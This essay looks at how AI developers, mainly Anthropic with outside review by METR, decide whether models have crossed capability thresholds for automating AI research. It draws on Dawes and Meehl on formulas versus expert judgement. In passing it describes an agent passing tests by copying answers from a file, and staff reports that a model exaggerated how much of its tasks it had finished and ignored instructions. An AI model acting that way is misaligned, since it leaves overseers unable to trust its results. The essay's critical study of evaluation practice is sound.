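*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) argues that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study it describes, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each sample and then rated its overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the doctors had recorded did.

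METR's first trial fits this pattern quite well. The developers gave useful forecasts and reports for individual tasks, and the researchers got a more accurate answer by combining these than the developers did by looking back on the whole experience.

A formula is also more consistent than an expert, who may judge the same case differently after a bad night's sleep or a memorable failure. Dawes reports that a formula built to imitate a particular expert usually predicts better than that expert, apparently because it applies the expert's policy without the lapses. The exact weights matter little. In all five data sets that Dawes compares, a formula that gave every factor equal weight was more accurate than the average judge.

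This is another reason to have AI testers record what happened, as Minnesota's supervisors do, instead of asking them whether a model is ready. A company could then combine the records using a rule written in advance. The testers would still have to choose what to record, and they could add to the list when they noticed something new.

### The broken leg

Even Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. In his example, a formula based on a professor's habits gives a high probability that he will go to the cinema tonight. If we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula, because the injury is plainly decisive and too rare for anyone to have included it.

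People can discover facts about an AI system that should override its test score. If an agent passes every test but a developer discovers that it copied the answers from a file, nobody should give it harder tasks based on that score.

Assessors may see a reason to overrule the test scores when there isn't one. Suppose a rule based on those scores would promote 1,000 systems, of which 900 are ready and 100 are not. Of those 100, 20 have an obvious fault that no test covers. An assessor blocks all 20 but also blocks 5% of the other 980 for no good reason. Those 49 include about 45 systems that are ready and 4 that are not. Altogether, the assessor prevents 24 bad promotions and delays 45 good ones.

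If promoting an unready system were only as bad as delaying a ready one, the company would do better without the assessor. The vetoes become worthwhile when promoting an unready system is about 1.9 times as bad. For an agent that handles patients' prescriptions, the ratio is surely much higher, so a human veto is worth having even if most vetoes are mistaken. The same reasoning does not justify letting people promote a system that the rule would hold back, because they would then risk making the worse mistake.

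A tester's feeling that a model is slightly off is a reason to look for a decisive fact, but it doesn't identify one, so it isn't a broken leg in Meehl's sense. A company could let testers pause a launch for a few days on a feeling alone, but allow a longer delay only if they identify a specific fault that someone else can check.

Grove and Meehl object to the suggestion that we can use both human judgment and statistical methods, because someone still has to combine the information into one prediction. This objection is weaker against a policy that requires both a passing score and human approval, because that policy is a fixed rule for combining the two and covers cases where they disagree.

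### A new model has no track record

Research on parolees and students may not apply to a new AI model. Burgess could check his count against the outcomes of 3,000 people, but when a developer finishes a new model, nobody has yet seen it succeed or fail at the harder work.

A laboratory that releases a few major models a year cannot use the most accurate kind of formula, whose weights come from past outcomes. Dawes reports that such a formula may need 15 or 20 past cases for each indicator before it predicts better than equal weights, so a laboratory with four indicators would need 60 to 80 earlier promotions with known results. By the time it has that many, the oldest will have little in common with its current systems.

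Equal weights can be set without past outcomes, and Dawes recommends them for this situation as long as people know whether a higher or lower score is better on each factor. The company would measure how far the new model is above or below the average of earlier models on each factor, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), and add up the results. The conversion matters because raw numbers on different scales can't sensibly be added. This may be one reason Grove and Meehl found that simple sums of raw scores did less well than carefully weighted formulas.

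For AI, people don't always know whether a high value on an indicator is good or bad. A high grade is a good sign in nearly any student, but a highly consistent agent may be consistently wrong, and the local learning coefficient was lower for the better solution in one kind of task and higher in another. An equal-weight rule should leave out such indicators, or use them only together with a measure of whether the answers are correct.

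Adding up scores also lets strengths hide a serious weakness. Suppose a new model is 1.5 standard deviations better than average at unfamiliar tasks, 1 better at consistency and 2 worse at reporting its failures. Its total is +0.5, so it would rate above average under the rule. This trade-off may be acceptable when a student's good grades make up for a weak reference, but not when an agent will work unsupervised. Serious faults need separate limits, as in the Princeton scheme.

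Another difference is that most of the older studies tested predictions of fairly common events, such as a poor grade or a return to crime. They provide little guidance about a disaster that might happen once in 100,000 tasks, because there would have been too few cases to develop a rule or train an expert.

This doesn't mean we should fall back on human judgement for new models, since experts also learn from past cases and their experience may become outdated as quickly as a formula. But people can still notice faults that nobody has listed, as GPT-4o's testers seem to have done. The older research therefore gives fairly good support for using a fixed rule to combine the things people already know to look for, but much less for ignoring anything else they notice.

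### Keeping score

AI developers could find out how good their assessors are by recording the assessors' forecasts, which would take very little effort. Dawes recommended that clinical psychologists keep careful records of their predictions about patients, made in advance so that hindsight couldn't alter them.

Before each promotion, every assessor would write down the probability that the system will have a serious failure in, say, its next 1,000 tasks. The company would define a serious failure beforehand, and an automatic rule would calculate its own probability from the test scores. Afterwards, the company would score each forecast by its squared error, with lower scores being better. The Princeton researchers' predictability metric is also based on squared error.

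Suppose a company promotes ten systems and two of them fail. An assessor who gave every system a 30% chance of failure would have a Brier score of 0.17, where lower is better. A rule that gave 60% to the two that failed and 10% to the others would score 0.04. Someone who knew only that a fifth of systems fail, and gave each one a 20% chance, would score 0.16, slightly better than the assessor.

Ten cases are too few to tell skill from luck. If the rule and the assessors disagree about 30% of promotions, and the rule is right in two-thirds of those disagreements, a company would need about 230 promotions to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A laboratory would take decades to release that many major models. A large company with agents in hundreds of teams could reach that number in a year or two, since each team's decision to reduce supervision counts as a promotion. It could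 get results faster by forecasting smaller events, such as whether a team will have to undo a particular code change.

The assessors should make their forecasts before they see what the rule predicts, or their forecasts will shift towards it. They could then see the prediction and revise their forecasts, which would show whether people who know the rule's answer can improve on it. This is the most useful comparison for a company that wants to let people overrule its tests.

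The company also has to test some of the systems it held back, or it will never discover that a cautious assessor was wrong. The sealed-off workplace trial from the previous section would do this, as long as the people checking the results don't know the forecasts. Dawes notes that an admissions officer may feel vindicated when a favoured candidate does well, although the university's teaching deserves much of the credit. Similarly, a team that trusts its agent may give it clearer instructions and easier tasks, so the company should give the same work to the systems it promoted and those it held back.

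## What can decide when a system passes every test?

A company can score its assessors' forecasts only once the outcomes are known, but it has to judge a new model before then. By 2026, the strongest models were passing most of the tests that might have helped. These tests were saturated, meaning that systems scored so high that the results could no longer distinguish between them or rule anything out. Anthropic had this problem repeatedly in 2026 when deciding whether its models could automate AI research.

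Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger precautions. According to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model can meet the threshold for AI research in two ways. It could be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress could speed up dramatically, which Anthropic takes to mean doubling, probably because AI is doing the research. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time that happens, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its own AI development.

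Declaring the threshold crossed too early would waste Anthropic's money and staff time. Missing it could be far worse, because a model that speeds up research brings the next model sooner, leaving less time to check that each one is safe before it helps build another. If missing the threshold is a hundred times as bad as declaring it too early, as in the earlier example, Anthropic should take the precautions once the chance that a model has crossed it passes about 1%.

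### A perfect score rules nothing out

If every capable model would pass a test, a failure shows that a model isn't capable. A pass may show very little. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could do a junior researcher's job. Any model that could do the job would pass the tests, but so would 80% of the models that couldn't. After a pass, the chance is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 24%.

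The company has learned almost nothing from the pass, and 24% is far above 1%. If the tests had stopped 90% of the incapable models, the same pass would have raised the chance to 71%. Either way, Anthropic would need grounds other than a pass to skip the precautions.

### Sixteen members of staff

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

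Asking them was a sensible idea, because they knew what the job involved.

But five of the 16 had first given an answer above the lowest one available. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One never directly answered the question, and Anthropic said this person had clearly been answering something else. METR thought it would be more accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer, and it expected Anthropic to correct its report.

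Checking only the worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose five of 16 people really think the model is more likely than not to qualify, but a fifth of people misread the question and give the opposite answer. One of the five will wrongly give a reassuring answer, and about two of the other eleven will wrongly give a worrying one. Following up the worrying answers corrects the two false alarms but leaves the false reassurance uncorrected. METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations. It had no reason to think they put strong pressure on anyone, and it rated this a minor issue.

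The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its opening line described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold out or in, and the crucial question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered this a minor problem too, along with the small number of respondents.

METR was more concerned about the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 49% had to tick the same box. If Anthropic should act at 1%, the first estimate means there is hardly a problem, while the second means it should have acted long ago. Asking more people wouldn't help, since 1,600 ticks in that box would leave the same range. METR also doubted that staff could estimate such things accurately, because developers in its own trial thought AI had sped them up when it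 had slowed them down.

Treating the answers as votes would lose even more information. If nine people put the chance that the model qualifies at 40% and seven put it at 60%, the majority thinks it probably doesn't qualify, but the average estimate is 49%. A majority vote on whether something is more likely than not makes sense only when the two possible mistakes are about equally bad.

### The right conclusion from weak evidence

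METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Its own tests persuaded it, as did months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science.

That seems a fair verdict on Opus 4.6, but it doesn't help much with the next model, because nobody has months of public experience with a model when making a decision before its release. When METR (2026) published the review on 8 May, Anthropic had already announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

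The survey question also had a three-month deadline. By May it had passed and Opus 4.6 had not visibly replaced anyone, so the fifteen seem to have been right. This can't show whether they were well calibrated, because their answers would have looked equally good whether they put the chance of replacement at 1% or 49%.

Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research, but METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without doing all of it. For example, it might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people chose what to study. This objection turned out to matter more than the details of the survey.

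### From task tests to daily use

By September, when it released Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had stopped running the old task tests for this decision. Recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. The company now gave most weight to its employees' experience using the model in daily work. They found that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers, "especially relatively senior ones".

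The standard of comparison had also risen. The February survey was about an entry-level researcher, but a model now had to be able to replace the entire research staff, which will take longer. However, the second condition, a doubling of the pace, covers the kind of partial automation that METR had said was missing from the February argument.

Anthropic reports that its staff found Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how much of a task it had finished, and ignored important instructions. It sometimes kept repeating an action that wasn't working, or destroyed its own work. These faults are good reasons not to leave a model in charge of a research project, but few of them would show up in a success rate.

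However, Anthropic gave no examples and no estimate of how often these things happened, so outsiders can't tell how far the model was from the threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic still makes these decisions largely on "vibes", collecting a lot of data and then deciding whether it feels like enough, without saying beforehand what result would change its mind. thezvi still thinks most of the decisions have been good.

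The list of faults is also much better evidence about whether a system can replace people than about whether it can speed up their work. An error-prone assistant that needs constant checking can still double a team's output if it is fast enough.

### One number for many tests

To judge speed, Anthropic uses an index that it adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. The index turns a model's results on many benchmarks into a single number. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the candidates together. In a simple version, a model with ability *C* gets this share of a benchmark right:

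1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

Here *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Anthropic fixes the scale by giving Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from June 2024, a score of 130.

According to thezvi, a gain of five points roughly doubles a model's chance of success at a given task. This is best read as doubling the odds, since a 60% chance can't double. A model that succeeded 20% of the time would then succeed 33% of the time, and one that succeeded 90% of the time would reach about 95%.

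An index handles saturation better than any single test because its hard benchmarks can still separate models that all pass the easy ones. But it becomes less precise as models approach perfect scores on the hard benchmarks too. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 158.20 to 169.00, which extends almost twice as far above the estimate as below it. This is probably because near-perfect results show that a model is at least this good, but not how much better it might be.

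The older Mythos 5 scored 159.46, with an interval from 156.30 to 165.46. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the typical error in their difference would be about 3.6 points, which is larger than the difference. The comparison is probably somewhat more precise than that, because the two models were scored on many of the same benchmarks and thezvi believes the real errors are smaller than the official ones.

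Anthropic's confidence intervals may also be too narrow unless it corrects for how it samples the benchmarks. It gets the intervals by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. These samples overlap so much that, for a simple average, their spread would be only half the true sampling error. In any case, intervals of this kind don't measure whether the benchmarks resemble research.

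### A jump or a steeper slope

Anthropic drew a straight line through the scores of its best models before Mythos Preview and compared later models with that line. Mythos Preview scored well above it, and its successors stayed above it by a similar margin. In September, Anthropic interpreted this as a single jump, after which progress had continued at the old rate with no sign of acceleration.

A jump is hard to distinguish from an acceleration in the first few months. In an invented example, the index used to rise by one point a month. It either jumped six points in April and then went back to one point a month, or started rising by two points a month the previous October. Either way, the April model is six points above the old trend. By September the two scenarios are five points apart, but the interval for Mythos 5.1 is nearly 11 points wide. Combining several models helps, though it may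 still take most of a year to be sure.

Anthropic changed its mind about ten weeks later. In its November system card for Claude 5.2, quoted by thezvi, it said that a "change of slope" now fitted the scores better than a one-time jump. The September interpretation was reasonable given the data, but it was also the reassuring one. Anthropic could instead have said that the scores were compatible with both no acceleration and substantial acceleration.

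### Problems that engineers had already solved

Anthropic also built a new test, CoBench, from its own history. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages from a time when something had gone wrong, and has to find the cause. Another model then uses a written marking scheme to compare that answer with the cause Anthropic's engineers eventually found.

This evaluation is much closer to real work than a typical benchmark. Anthropic said it expects a model that could fully replace its research staff to score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored lower, which is evidence that it couldn't fully replace them.

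Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly lower on the test than Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, although Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have done shorter investigations in the test. This is plausible, but it would mean that a difference of a few points can reflect how long a model investigates as well as how capable it is.

CoBench tests whether a model can find the cause of a known fault, which is different from deciding which experiment to run next, so a score of 90% would not prove that the model could replace a researcher. The 85% mark also applies only to replacing people. A model that found 60% of the causes within minutes might speed up research enormously, but Anthropic has not named a score at which such a speedup would be worrying.

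It could also check the 85% figure by having its own researchers take the test on problems from teams they had never worked with. If they averaged 70%, the 85% mark would be too high, because a model could match them and still appear to fall well short.

### Measurements that arrive late

Anthropic has other measures of how fast its research is going, most of which it removed from the public version of its August Risk Report. In September it said that these measures showed no sustained doubling caused by AI, but admitted that they lag, so it would have trouble noticing a very recent acceleration.

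Some delay is unavoidable when a company looks for a sustained change. If research suddenly became twice as fast, its average pace over the previous 12 months would be 1.5 times the old pace after six months and double it after a year. A company that waited for the average to double would therefore be a year late, and by then its researchers would have done work that would previously have taken two years.

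METR also examined Mythos 5.1 before its release. It had ten working days of access to the model, scores from Anthropic on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Mythos 5.1 was much better than Anthropic's earlier models at a contest to train a small language model quickly, where progress is easy to measure. It was still below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't reliably carry out research projects of several weeks by itself, but would noticeably speed up people who could.

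Anthropic described these findings as consistent with its own assessment. That is fair on the question of replacing researchers. But METR had said it wasn't checking whether the model met a threshold, and it made no numerical estimate of the speed-up. It also thought the training contest result was consistent with an above-trend improvement in some of the relevant skills.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

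By then METR had started a much deeper investigation. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, after 11 weeks of work with internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. It put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause.

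Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The tasks were also easy to check, and AI has been improving fastest on tasks of that kind.

In a separate review of the August Risk Report, METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, Anthropic was already past the threshold when it concluded in September that Mythos 5.1 had not reached it.

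Employees' own estimates would have raised the alarm much earlier, but on poor evidence. In an April survey, they estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, those using the best internal model put the figure at about 12. METR treated the later answers as very weak evidence because people had given them with little effort in informal polls.

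Even accurate answers would not translate directly into faster progress. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

times as fast. If AI helps with 60% of the work, a fourfold gain makes the company 1.8 times as fast and a twelvefold gain makes it 2.2 times as fast. The remaining 40%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, soon becomes the main constraint. A company can't get from its employees' impressions to its overall pace without knowing how large that remainder is.

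Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used people's output to estimate the gain. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa applied standard economic models, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about quality, because an agent can easily write 500 lines where a person would have written 100.

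### Two answers in two days

In its 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", as reported by Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The next day, the company announced in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus that the threshold had been met.

These statements are less contradictory than they sound. The policy applies when Anthropic either observes or expects enough acceleration. The first statement was about one model, and the second was about the models the company expected to build. Zinner accepts that both can be true.

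thezvi argues that Mythos 5.2 should have counted as well. Anthropic's own estimate of its rate of progress was 1.88 times the old rate, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of the 100 recalculations came out at 2 or more. If the recalculations are a rough guide to the probability, there was about a one in three chance that the pace had doubled. A company that waits until its best estimate passes 2 is treating a missed threshold as no worse than a false alarm, much as the February survey did with its 50% option. If missing the threshold were even three times as bad, Anthropic should have acted at 25%.

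There is a decent reply to this. The estimate of 1.88 covers acceleration from every cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, as METR tentatively suggests, its own contribution is

1 + 0.8 × 0.88 ≈ 1.7.

For AI alone to double the pace, the total would have to reach 2.25, almost the top of Anthropic's interval. So it matters a lot whether the threshold means a doubling mostly due to AI or one that AI would have produced by itself. In September, Anthropic spoke of an "AI-attributable" doubling, which suggests the stricter meaning. Its description of the policy, which refers to dramatic acceleration for reasons that probably relate to automation, fits the looser one better. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra read the policy and METR's findings and thought the threshold had already been crossed. Anthropic could end this part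 of the dispute by choosing one meaning before its next measurement.

### Who has to prove what

Anthropic handles saturated tests differently for other dangers. Mythos 5.1 exceeded the levels that Anthropic considers notable on several tests related to known biological weapons. The company said it was hard to be fully confident whether the model had crossed the first of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but it applied the safeguards anyway. A version of the model without safeguards also scored in a worrying range on a test of running influence campaigns, but Anthropic called that result inconclusive, partly because the test seemed saturated.

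With AI research, the company set the saturated tests aside and looked for positive signs that the threshold had been crossed. It had acted on biology because it couldn't rule out the danger, but here it waited for confirmation. Waiting for confirmation is much weaker protection when the measurements are known to lag.

Anthropic has some good reasons for the difference. If it had treated saturation as enough, it would have declared the threshold met in February for a model that, as METR agrees, could not automate research. Repeated false alarms would be expensive and might lead people to ignore a real one. A company can also screen conversations for dangerous biology without slowing down most of its users, whereas the precautions for AI research affect everything its own researchers do. It is also reasonable to give a lot of weight to employees' daily experience on the narrower question of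 whether a model can replace a researcher, since they see how it handles research work.

The company has also been fairly open about its doubts. In February it disclosed that five people had initially answered differently, and warned that such assessments would become more ambiguous. In August it said it was less confident than before. It then let METR look for evidence against the company's position.

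Anthropic could also introduce its precautions in stages. It could start the less disruptive ones, such as closer monitoring of its research agents, when the chance of a doubling reaches a few percent, and hold back the most disruptive ones until the chance reaches perhaps 20%. This would reduce both the harm from a false alarm and the danger of a late decision.

### What would settle the dispute

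Harder tests are an obvious remedy, as long as they measure what the models still do badly, because a test that models still fail can again rule out a capability. METR thinks research depends heavily on foresight and judgement when feedback is scarce and expensive, and Mythos 5.1 was weakest on tests of this kind.

But models may soon pass new tests too. METR was told that an early version of Mythos 5.2 solved a clear majority of a set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. It also came close to the maximum score on a long internal task of which earlier models had solved between half and three-quarters. Anthropic would need the next test ready before models pass the current one. It could also publish success rates for different kinds of real research work, as OpenAI has done for its agents, because a model can average 80% and still lack an essential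 skill.

Surveys would be easy to improve. METR recommends neutral wording, more respondents, and letting people give any percentage, or at least offering an answer such as "under 1%". Anthropic should also say how much each person had used the model. To check for misunderstandings, it could follow up on a random sample of answers and publish the original answers alongside the revised ones. Some questions should have answers that anyone can verify later, such as whether the model will complete a particular project within three months without help. The company could then score the replies as forecasts.

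A randomised trial could measure the speed-up more directly. Developers in METR's second trial disliked working without AI, but they might accept being randomly assigned the newest model or the previous one for a few weeks. The difference in their speed would show what the new model adds. The trial would miss some of what determines the company's pace, since teams share computers and build on one another's results, but its result would depend much less on where someone draws a trend line.

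Outside assessors have no launch to protect. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk in both of its reviews, but it called the evidence inadequate in the first and said in the second that the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Outside assessors can still be wrong. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The investigation helped by giving outsiders enough data to change their minds.

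Other people can't check that data because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious concern, and publishing everything could worsen the risk that METR was investigating. A second group of assessors with the same access would partly solve the problem, because the public could at least see whether the two groups agreed. METR also can't make Anthropic act on its findings, unlike the officials who restricted Waymo's cars.

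The lag is easiest to reduce with leading indicators, which change before the overall pace does. METR suggests tracking how efficiently Anthropic's methods use computing power and how much it spends on different parts of research. Anthropic has since created another possible indicator, an index of how much research work AI does. Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Leading meant completing most of a task from a brief instruction under human oversight. Even if the categories are rough, a rise that large in six months is easy to detect. Unreleased models also provide early evidence. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in a system card for a smaller model, and METR's estimate was 1.9, partly because it included unreleased models.

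An indicator gives useful warning only if the company has decided beforehand at what level to act. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. If it had planned to start strengthening its security at 1.5 times, the work would have begun in September.
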